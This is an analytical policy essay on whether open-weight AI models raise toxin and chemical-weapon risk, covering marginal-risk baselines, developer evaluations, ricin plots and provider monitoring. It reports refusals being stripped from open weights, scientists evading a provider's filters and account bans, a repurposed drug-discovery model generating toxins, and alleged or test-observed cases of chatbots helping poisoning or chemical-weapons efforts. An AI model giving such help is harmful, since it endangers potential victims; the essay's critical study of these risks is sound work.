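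Two other features of the report limit what we can learn from it about toxins. First, much of its discussion of misuse concerns specialised chemistry software, while the debate over open release is mostly about general-purpose models. This distinction is becoming less important because general-purpose models can increasingly operate such software themselves, but a finding about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. Second, software that plans chemical reactions is of little use to someone interested in ricin, which the castor plant produces naturally.

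Both sides can find support in the report. The group expects signs of misuse to appear increasingly in what people ask computer systems, and less in what they buy or build. It recommends that the OPCW develop a list of warning signs, including unusual patterns of questions. This favours hosted models, because someone has to be able to see the questions. But none of the group's 16 recommendations is to keep model weights private. Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of the findings, that the group kept to scientific and technical questions and left political ones to the OPCW's director-general and member states.

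### The 2022 drug-discovery case

The best-known example of AI and chemical weapons is an experiment that Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins published in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They took a commercial model built to find new medicines and changed its settings so that it looked for poisonous molecules instead. According to the OPCW group, the model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them and withheld some details of the work.

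The experiment showed that a tool for designing medicines can also design poisons with little modification. Drug companies try to predict toxicity so they can avoid it, but someone who wants to make a poison could use the same predictions. The OPCW group concluded that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemicals.

The experiment showed much less about production. Toxicity predictions can be wrong, and a molecule predicted to be deadly may be unstable or impossible to make. Specialists ran the model, so the experiment did not test what a novice would have done with it.

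It also isn't clear that the difficulty of designing new toxins has prevented attacks. Chemists have known of extremely poisonous substances for more than a century, and someone who wants to poison people doesn't need a new one. New molecules are more worrying if a government wants a weapon its enemies can't recognise. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still forbid such a weapon, but inspectors might find it harder to detect.

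General-purpose chatbots can now do something similar. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes conversations with leading chatbots that scientists shared with the New York Times. In one, a model altered the formula of a medicine to produce a supposed new toxin. Developers replied that many of the tests used older models and that the answers wouldn't meaningfully help an untrained person. The same limits apply as in 2022. The conversations show what a model will write for a scientist trying to get a worrying answer, but nobody made the toxin or compared the answers with what the scientist could have found elsewhere.

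### The record of toxin plots

Ricin has the longest public record. The Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, an Indian think tank cited by Alexe, has counted more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, which the institute attributes to the people involved generally producing crude material.

Medical reviewers have reached similar conclusions. According to *Medical Countermeasures against Ricin Intoxication*, the instructions that circulate among extremists couldn't produce mass casualties. *Ricin as a weapon of mass terror*, a review written before chatbots existed, concludes that terrorists working in a kitchen or a poorly equipped laboratory lack the technical and logistical ability to carry out a mass attack, and that ricin doesn't deserve the public alarm it has caused.

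The count can't rule out a success rate of a few per cent. Even if all 40 cases were serious, independent attempts at mass murder, and each had a 7% chance of succeeding, there would be about a 5% chance that none succeeded. Many of the 40 weren't serious attempts. For example, after London police arrested a group of men over an alleged ricin plot in 2003, government scientists found no ricin, though the public didn't learn this until 2005. If only ten of the cases were serious, the same calculation can't rule out a success rate of about 25%.

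The count also leaves out most of what people use poison for. Ricin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov in London in 1978, and an attack on one person needs far less material than an attack on a crowd. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026) reports a lawsuit against OpenAI alleging that its chatbot helped with an attempted domestic murder. Judging the danger only by the chance of mass casualties overlooks attacks on individuals, which do less harm but are probably much more common.

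Nearly all of the record predates capable AI models, and it covers only one toxin, ricin. Terrorists using books and the internet did badly with it. That is a useful baseline, but it can't show how the next group would do with a model.

### Did AI help in Gujarat?

The most discussed recent case is from India, where police in Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men in November 2025 and accused them of working for the Islamic State's Khorasan branch. The National Investigation Agency, the central government's counterterrorism agency, charged all three in May 2026. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports that they allegedly planned to poison people in public places with ricin. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) reports that the doctor had allegedly turned his home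 into a secret laboratory.

Accounts of how far the doctor got conflict. In ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, an investigator said that he hadn't finished making the poison and that nobody yet knew how pure it was, but that the process "seemed to be perfect". Deccan Chronicle reported that police had seized a large quantity of ricin. The London case is a reason to wait for laboratory results before believing the more alarming version.

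The claim that AI was involved comes mainly from Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), which says the doctor used search engines and ChatGPT to look up materials and where to get them. Alexe repeats this and calls it an early example of AI use in a toxin plot.

The evidence that the doctor used ChatGPT is thin. Indago, a company that sells report-writing software, compiled its assessment from press reports. It says that it generated the draft with its software and changed only the formatting afterwards, and it tells readers to check critical details themselves. One of the press reports it cites for the claim, The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor’s ricin terror plot*, doesn't mention ChatGPT. Neither does ThePrint's article or News On AIR's summary of the charges. The doctor may well have used a chatbot, as hundreds of millions of people did in 2025, but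 the public record doesn't establish it.

Even if he did, it probably made little difference. The Federal reports that a handler abroad sent him instructions over Telegram, a messaging app. He reportedly told interrogators that he had been researching ricin for 15 years, starting more than a decade before ChatGPT came out. Statements made in custody aren't very reliable, but if this one is even roughly true, he had the knowledge he needed long before a model could have helped him. ThePrint attributes his arrest to a confidential tip-off, and no one has reported that a chatbot's safeguards or a suspicious seller stopped him.

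This makes the Gujarat case a poor example for either side. It doesn't show that AI made a toxin plot possible. It also doesn't show that AI is useless to plotters, because this plotter had other help and the police interrupted him.

### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Many people on the release side think that the failures in this record have a common cause. Their argument has three premises.

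1. Making an effective weapon takes practical skill, which people acquire by doing the work.
2. Text can't convey that skill, so a model can't either.
3. Few would-be attackers have the skill already or can recruit someone who does.

If all three are true, a model that gives excellent advice will still not produce many more successful attacks.

People who argue that skill matters usually cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. It had plenty of money, university-trained scientists and years to work with little interference, yet its attempts to use botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. They argue that if a group like that could fail, someone working alone with a chatbot has little chance.

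Aum failed with a toxin but had some success, though far less than it had hoped, with a synthetic chemical. It made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than 20 people with it in attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo. This difference is another reason to consider chemistry and toxins separately. The cult's failures don't prove that its scientists lacked practical skill. They worked in secret, in a hurry and for an erratic leader, and may simply have made bad decisions, which a good adviser can help with.

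The ricin cases are ambiguous for the same reason. Extremists have had written instructions for decades and have still failed to cause mass casualties. Perhaps they lacked the skill to follow the instructions, in which case a chatbot wouldn't have helped much. Or perhaps the instructions were bad, and a chatbot might have helped. The reanalysis of the Boston trial found both problems.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the skill barrier is overrated. One of their examples is the Norwegian extremist who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011. He did complex chemical work to make the explosive, although he had no scientific training. They also look at earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. They use these cases to list what a technical project needs to succeed,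 and argue that a language model can put those things into words.

They mainly dispute the second premise. They think that what people call tacit knowledge is often just knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down. They tested this in conversations with three models from 2024, including Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. They report that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

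The bomb is a counterexample to the claim that an untrained person working alone can't do difficult chemistry. But it is one case, and people remember it because it worked. To know how strong the barrier is, we would also need to count the people who tried something similar and gave up, hurt themselves or got caught. Explosives also aren't toxins, so we have to extrapolate from a different field, as we do with the virus trials.

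The conversations prove less than Brent and McKelvey suggest. They show that a model can accurately describe the steps to someone who can check the description, but not that a novice could follow it. The Boston trial was too small to refute Brent and McKelvey, but it deserves more weight than the conversations because it directly tested what happens when novices try to act on a model's advice.

The third premise deserves more attention. Most people who want to poison someone have no laboratory training, but some do, and a terrorist group can try to recruit them. Trained people don't need a model to learn technique, though they may still need one for facts outside their speciality. The premise may also weaken with time, since the OPCW group expects automated laboratories to take over some of the work that now needs skilled people.

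Brent and McKelvey's argument poses a problem for supporters of restriction, because the Norwegian bomber had no AI model. If a determined amateur could manage with what was available in 2011, the barrier was already low, and restricting models won't raise it much. To justify restriction, supporters need to show that models provide knowledge that people can put into words, that attackers need, and that they can't easily find elsewhere. The most plausible candidate is advice on what to do when a procedure fails. Written instructions rarely cover every mistake a beginner can make, but a model can answer questions about a particular mistake.

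A trial could separate these explanations better than more case histories can. Researchers could give two groups of novices the same good instructions for making a harmless protein, and give only one group a model. If both groups failed equally often, that would suggest the difficulty is in technique. If the group with the model did much better, hands-on skill would be a weaker protection than the release side assumes. Researchers would then need to find out whether a model that was already free to download could have given the same help.

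## Marginal risk and the argument that one more open model changes little

The case for release often rests on marginal risk, which is the risk one more release adds to what already exists.

1. People who want to make a toxin can already get similar help elsewhere.
2. Publishing this model would therefore add little risk.
3. Nobody should block a release that adds little risk.

This argument is attractive because a developer can make it without showing that the model is harmless or that a novice would lack the hands-on skill to use its advice, both of which are hard to prove. But the developer still has to decide what "elsewhere" means, and that choice can change the result a great deal.

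Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from a kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds and the harm that each success does. Marginal risk is then a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 20 people a year try to poison a crowd. With only the internet, 2% of them would succeed. With the best open-weight model available today, 5% would, and with a new model, 5.5% would. The new model would therefore add 0.1 successful attacks a year compared with today's open models, or 0.7 compared with the internet alone. Both calculations are correct, but the choice of baseline changes the result sevenfold.

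### Where the idea came from

In 2023 several studies warned that open models could help people make biological weapons or commit cybercrime. Critics complained that the studies hadn't checked what people could do without those models. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Bommasani, Kapoor and others suggested in an early policy brief that people consider marginal risk instead, meaning the risk open models add compared with either closed models or older technology.

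In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the idea of marginal risk into a six-step method. The analyst describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, the defences that exist without them, the evidence that open models add risk, and how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, then states the assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. The study on biological weapons omitted four steps, including the existing risk and the evidence of added risk.

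This criticism was fair, but weak evidence of added risk doesn't show that the added risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues themselves noted that a study with gaps isn't necessarily wrong. They did find considerable marginal risk from open models in one area, fake sexual images of real people. They also warned that their method alone can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

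After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. It considered marginal risk partly to keep rules for open models from being unduly stricter than rules for other systems that pose a similar risk. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, so it advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

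NTIA admitted that evidence of danger might appear only after somebody had built or released a dangerous model. That would be too late if the weights were open, which is a serious problem for a policy of monitoring.

The models of early 2024, such as Llama 2, were far weaker than today's, so these findings about risk are out of date. The method is still used, mostly by developers assessing their own releases.

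### gpt-oss and Code World Model

OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Because users could alter it, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues made a version as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They tested it against three open-weight models from Chinese companies and o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

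On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered version beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On tests run with SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model of the time. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

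This assessment was careful by the standards of the field because it tested a worst case. It compared an altered gpt-oss with unaltered versions of other open models, which probably made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was. If so, the comparison erred on the side of caution.

The comparison with o3 is less convincing as a measure of marginal risk. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without the usual refusals, to represent the most help a determined attacker might get from it. If the public version's safeguards worked, attackers couldn't get that much help, so the unrestricted version doesn't belong in the baseline. The comparison was a better measure of absolute danger, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for stronger safeguards.

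Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) makes a simpler comparison for a fairly small open-weight programming model. On the chemical and biological tests, Code World Model scored no higher than three other open models: Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss. Meta concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe.

That is plausible for a small coding model, but Meta's evidence is weaker than OpenAI's. Meta assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in language models, so it didn't test an altered version. But one expert is enough, because someone who strips the safeguards from a model can pass the result to many other people, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Meta's assessment also covered little chemistry. Of the ten or so tests it lists under chemical and biological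 risk, only WMDP, the multiple-choice test, has a chemistry part.

### Beam

The most detailed recent example is Beam, the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) applies what the company calls a marginal risk framework and compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models, including gpt-oss. The table gives the results of four written biology tests.

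| Test | Beam | Best other open model | Expert reference score | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology troubleshooting | 52% | 56.4% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 60.7% | 31% | 1st |

Beam also ranked eleventh on two tests of computer-based work with DNA sequences. It refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate among the models, but users can remove those refusals.

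Beam looks ordinary among the open models, but all 13 beat the expert reference score on the test about human pathogens, and the weakest scored 48.3%. Written tests exaggerate practical help, as the Boston trial suggested, so these scores don't mean the models are expert assistants in a laboratory. But a developer who compares models only with one another can easily overlook how capable the whole group has become.

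Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific or technical education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historic pandemic virus, and did no laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.

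Reflection AI treated this as slight evidence that Beam was safer than Kimi K3. It also concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. That is harder to accept, because nobody in the trial worked without a model, so it couldn't measure how much the models helped compared with the internet alone. The zeros suggest that neither model turns most untrained people into competent planners. But a dangerous model might help only a few people, and we can't tell whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well with a search engine.

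The groups were also too small to rule out occasional successes with Beam. Even if a quarter of all novices could score 56 with it, the chance that none of the ten did would be about 6%. Refusals may explain some of the difference too. If the version of Beam in the trial refused as often as the released one, people with Kimi K3 had an advantage that would disappear once someone removed Beam's refusals.

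Nemesys Insights, a research firm that helped Reflection AI design its scoring, also worked with Amazon on a study with a different baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared non-experts who used a model to plan attacks with non-experts who had only public tools, such as a search engine. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted toxins as biological. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

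Reflection AI's study is a partial exception to the lack of controlled trials in chemistry, though it tested plans on paper and not laboratory work. It measured whether the company's model helps more than a competitor's, which the Beam trial couldn't do. Gupta and colleagues tested whether a model helps at all. A company could get a reassuring result from a comparison with a competitor even if both models were dangerous.

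For chemical weapons, Reflection AI relied on the chemistry part of WMDP and an outside evaluation. Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP, and the 13 models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. The company concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge was comparable to that of other open models and did not go beyond publicly available science. The score supports the comparison, at least for this kind of question. But it is only weak evidence about Beam's knowledge of toxins, and none of the tests Reflection AI names is specifically about them.

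The company called Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline" and rated Beam's biological and chemical risks as Limited. It defines a Limited model as one that doesn't materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". A future model could therefore be far more dangerous than Beam and receive the same rating if those models had become equally dangerous.

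### Moving and fixed baselines

Reflection AI and Meta used a moving baseline, which is whatever open models can do at the time of release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline, which is the set of tools that people had at a chosen date. A model reaches its High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to "tools available in 2021". Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2023.

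When the baseline includes each newly released model, each release can make the next one easier to justify. OpenAI judged gpt-oss acceptable in 2025 partly because earlier open models were nearly as capable. Meta and Reflection AI then included gpt-oss in the baseline for their own models in 2026, and another developer can now include Beam.

Judging each release only by the risk it adds can miss a large total increase. Suppose someone trying to make a toxin has a 1% chance of success, and regulators allow any release that raises the current chance by less than 15%. Ten developers publish models one after another, and each raises the current chance by 10%. Regulators would allow all ten releases, which together would raise the chance to about 2.6%.

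| Release | Rise caused by this release | Total rise since the start | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 2nd | 10% | 21% | 1.21% |
| 5th | 10% | 61% | 1.61% |
| 8th | 10% | 114% | 2.14% |
| 10th | 10% | 159% | 2.59% |

Each developer stays under the 15% limit, but together their releases multiply the chance of success by about 2.6. If the baseline had been fixed, regulators applying the same limit would have stopped the second release. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own method, advising developers to consider absolute risk as well because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release causing a clear jump in risk.

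The example assumes that each new model is better than every model before it, and most aren't. Beam was behind several competitors on most of the tests, and a release that only matches what people already have adds nothing to the total risk. The risk builds up only when a developer moves ahead of the rest, even slightly, and small advances are hard to detect. Beam led the human pathogens test by 0.3 points, which may well be chance on a test of only 100 questions. But if testers dismiss every small lead as chance, they will also miss a run of real ones.

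Fixed baselines have the opposite problem. Models have improved so much since 2021 that more and more of them will count as a big advance on that year's tools, even when a dozen stronger models are already free to download. A developer who measured only against 2021 would learn how far AI has raised the risk overall, which is useful for deciding how much to spend on defences, but not whether publishing one more model makes any difference.

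Developers also choose their own comparison models, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI chose three open models and a hosted one, Meta chose three, and Reflection AI chose 12. Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, that judgements of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Nothing in the method prevents a developer who wants a reassuring result from picking strong competitors and tests on which those competitors do well, though I know of no evidence that any of these companies did so.

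OpenAI's policy also lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. OpenAI's conditions for an adjustment include first confirming that the risk has changed and announcing the adjustment publicly. Those conditions help, but the least careful developer could still influence what the others do. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker thresholds, its competitors come under pressure to match them.

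They propose a common minimum for all companies, based on expected harm. But when they tried to set one for biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a number. The same would almost certainly be true of toxins, which have had less research.

### Would blocking one release achieve anything?

Supporters of release have two good replies to the accumulation example. The first is that using a fixed baseline can be unfair to later developers. Suppose regulators block any model that would bring the chance of success to at least twice the baseline. In the example, they would let seven developers publish and stop the eighth, although its model adds the same 10% as each of the others. The eighth could reasonably complain that it was being penalized for what the first seven did. This objection is similar to NTIA's concern about holding open models to a stricter standard than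 other systems of similar risk.

The other reply is that blocking the release would be pointless. If seven equally good models are already on thousands of computers, keeping the eighth private won't stop anybody from making a toxin and will only deny the model to people with legitimate uses for it. This seems to me the best argument for releasing a model like Beam, and the growth in total risk doesn't refute it. A high total risk is a reason to strengthen other defences, but withholding the eighth model wouldn't lower it.

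The reply works only if the other models are equal, and similar test scores don't prove that they are. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar scores could still differ in how easy they are to run or alter, or in how often they make things up. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power that many models of its class use. That benefits ordinary users, but it would also make the same help cheaper for a poisoner. Beam is still too large for most people to run at home, so the effect on novices may be small unless another company hosts it.

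The reply also fails when developers move at the same time. Suppose two companies have finished equally capable models, both well ahead of anything free to download. If one company is going to publish anyway, the other adds almost nothing by publishing too, so each can say that blocking its own release would be pointless. But if regulators blocked both, the new capability would stay out of public hands, at least until somebody else caught up. The two releases together can therefore carry a large risk, even though each adds almost none when judged on the assumption that the other will happen.

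The argument that one more open model changes little is much stronger for a developer who follows than for one who leads. A company whose model is clearly behind several open ones can fairly rely on it if it has tested the relevant abilities with refusals removed. A company about to release the most capable open model can't, because no equally capable model is already free to download. It has to show either that the extra help is harmless or that the benefits are worth the extra risk.

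The leader's decision is the one that changes what attackers can get, which is a reason to treat the leader more strictly even if that may seem unfair. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models, argue for extra caution on similar grounds. They say tests before an open release should trigger concern at a lower level of capability than tests of a hosted model, because the developer loses the controls that could reduce some of the risk later.

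## What restricted access can stop, and for how long

The case for restricting access depends on the controls that a developer has when it hosts a model but loses when it publishes the weights.

1. Some people who want to make a toxin would turn to a hosted model, and the provider would stop, catch or slow down a good many of them.
2. A provider that has been too permissive can correct its mistake, but nobody can recall published weights.
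3. People whom the provider turns away can't get equal help from a model that they can download.
4. So keeping the model hosted prevents some attacks.

Open models keep improving, so premise 3 may hold only for a while. Once it fails, restricting access will only have delayed the danger. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do in the meantime.

### Why a release is permanent

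Anyone who downloads a model can copy it, so its developer can't take it back after publishing it. Stephen Casper and colleagues warned in a survey that open-weight models "spread irreversibly", according to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on Substack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same point in a July 2026 statement that also opposed banning open models and called the harmless ones a public good. Anthropic gains from this argument because it sells access to hosted models. But OpenAI accepted much the same premise when it tested an altered version of gpt-oss before publishing the model.

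Refusal training offers little protection after release, because it changes what a model will answer but leaves the dangerous facts in the weights. Filtering those facts out of the training data may protect for longer. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes a project called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers removed material about biological risks from the training data of some small language models. The models did little better than chance on tests of that knowledge and kept their general abilities, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Further training on a large set of the missing documents restored only part of the knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it. Information about toxins would probably be harder to filter out than weapons research on viruses, because much of it comes from ordinary medicine and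 food safety.

The fact that a release can't be undone is a reason to wait only if the developer expects to learn something by waiting. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous. Publishing it now would bring benefits worth 20 points, and publishing it after six months would bring 18. If the model is dangerous, publishing it would also do 100 points of harm.

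- Publishing now is worth 20 − 10 = 10 points on average.
- If six months of testing would reliably reveal the danger, the developer can publish only if the model is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 points.
- If the tests would reveal nothing, the developer publishes later and just as blindly, so waiting is worth 18 − 10 = 8 points.

A company is close to the last case if it withholds a model because of toxins but runs no trial that could show whether the model helps people make them. Hosting the model is better than waiting, because users get many of the benefits immediately and the company can learn from what they ask.

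### Five cases from Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the best public evidence of what a provider can learn this way. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of this kind.

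| What the scientists were working on | What Anthropic's biology filter did |
|---|---|
| A grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests |
| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones |
| A grant application on how poxviruses evade immune defences | Let the work through, because it focused on weakening the virus |
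| A catalogue of animal venom components, with software to improve them for use as medicines | Let the work through |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Let nearly all the work through |

Anthropic had records of what these people asked and which requests its filter blocked, so that part of its account is probably accurate. Outsiders can't check it because the company withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries. It said that naming them could expose them to harm, and that it was not claiming that they meant to cause harm.

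Other parts of the account are Anthropic's inferences. The company concluded from later documents that the chikungunya work had gone beyond a funding proposal. It also estimated that Claude's help with the bird flu project was mostly clerical. That is plausible for weak models, but the company was judging its own product. It took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to certain governments routinely get around its access rules, not as evidence of an imminent attack.

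The filter let the research through in three of the five cases, but the New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, suggests that the safeguards stopped all of it. The article explains that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate and chose to be cautious.

*Anthropic report*, by the physician Céline Gounder (2026), collects the views of several biosecurity experts. Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University said that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens all circulate naturally and threaten public health, so scientists have good reasons to study them, and the US military funds similar work. To judge a project, he would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution and its funding. Hiding from Anthropic could be a sign of a secret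 programme, but it could also mean that scientists wanted the best available tool and lived in a country where they weren't allowed to use it.

Koblentz's objection seems right, so the cases are limited evidence on premise 1. They show that a provider can find work that deserves a closer look, but not that a provider has stopped a weapon.

Gounder objects that all of this was voluntary, since no US law required Anthropic to build the filter or publish what it found. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the company but raised the same objection. A less careful provider could host an equally capable model without monitoring its users, who would then be almost as hard to observe as people who run an open model at home.

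### What monitoring did for toxins

The biology filter did little to stop the two toxin cases, which are the most relevant here. Anthropic says this was by design, because the filter is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Both projects involved new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. The company banned the accounts because their users were in places where it doesn't offer Claude, so a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might have continued.

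The researcher in the redesign case told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports. That looks suspicious, but a scientist might also do it to protect unpublished results. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably identify intent in this kind of technical work, and that providers need to know who their users are.

Monitoring worked better for finding out who was using the models and for what. One blocked request about chikungunya led investigators to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. A check of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody could have checked people running a model on their own computers this way.

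Banning accounts worked less well. Anthropic shut down the chikungunya platform's accounts in May 2026, but its operator was back within days. The operator also sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't name the model that received the refused requests or say whether it answered them. If it did, the refusals achieved little except to move the work to a model Anthropic couldn't monitor.

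A ban also can't take back what a user has already made. In one of the report's conventional weapons cases, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

All five biology cases involved working scientists, so they provide almost no evidence about lone poisoners. A lone poisoner might be easier to catch, since Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated. Some would-be poisoners may never ask a model for help because they expect someone to notice, and they would not appear in any monitoring report.

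### When a hosted model fails

In a lawsuit filed in November 2026 concerning a much more ordinary kind of poisoning, a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to kill him. This account comes from KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026), which draws on reports by NBC News, USA Today and Bloomberg.

The man became severely ill in July 2025 and recovered. He alleges that over several months the chatbot encouraged his wife and gave her practical instructions, including how to conceal the plan. Police found evidence that she had used ChatGPT to research lethal combinations of drugs. But prosecutors dropped charges of attempted murder and food contamination in April 2026 for lack of evidence, and she faces no criminal charges. No court has found that anyone poisoned him or that ChatGPT helped.

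OpenAI responded that "safety is a top priority" and said it had banned the user, cooperated with the police, and since strengthened ChatGPT's safety features. The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and makes nine legal claims, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026).

If the allegations are true, OpenAI's safeguards failed repeatedly with a user who had no special skill. That would be a serious problem for premise 1, because poisonings within a household are probably much more common than terrorist attacks with toxins. KNST AM 790 gives no date for the ban, so the ban doesn't show that OpenAI noticed anything before the police did. However, the lawsuit quotes chat logs, which a provider may keep even after a user tries to delete them, whereas someone running a model at home controls the only copy.

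The case is limited evidence about toxins and current models. It concerns prescription drugs, and Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* reports that the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o too late to make a difference in this case.

OpenAI has used a different defence over a mass shooting in Florida that led to a lawsuit (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the gunman, and the company replied that the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available in public sources. Supporters of open release make the same argument about marginal risk. If it is correct, refusing would have made little difference. The argument may be correct for some answers and wrong for others, but a company that relies on it can't also claim that refusing to give those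 answers protects the public.

Tests have found failures too. When Anthropic's models operated a computer in tests, they knowingly helped, "in small ways", with efforts to make chemical weapons, according to a February 2026 Anthropic report quoted by the defence news site SOFX. In one of Anthropic's hacking investigations, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user obscured the purpose.

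A safeguard that often fails can still prevent harm. Let u be the share of would-be poisoners who would use the model, s the share of those whom the provider stops, and r the share of the people it stops who then find equal help elsewhere. The share whom restriction actually deprives of help is

u × s × (1 − r).

In an invented example, half of all would-be poisoners would use the model, the provider stops 60% of those, and a third of the people it stops find a substitute. Restriction then keeps 20% of all would-be poisoners from getting a model's help. If an equally good open model appears and the share who find a substitute (r) rises to 90%, that 20% falls to 3%, even though the provider's safeguards are as good as before. This is why the lag between hosted and open models matters.

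### Predicting the first attack

Nobody has publicly confirmed a major terrorist attack that depended on AI. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, starts from a hypothetical one and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind.

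Whether the attacker used a hosted or an open model would matter for the dispute over release. Essential help from a hosted model would mean that refusals or monitoring had failed, while essential help from an open model would mean that premise 3 was false for at least one attack.

Predictions about this are hard to score fairly, though. Investigators can ask a provider for records, but they may never learn that someone used a model at home and then erased it, so the cases that reach the public will tend to involve hosted models. Tom's Guide describes the North Carolina case as the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years. That count partly reflects how many people use ChatGPT and how easily lawyers can sue its maker, so it doesn't show that hosted models are more dangerous than open ones.

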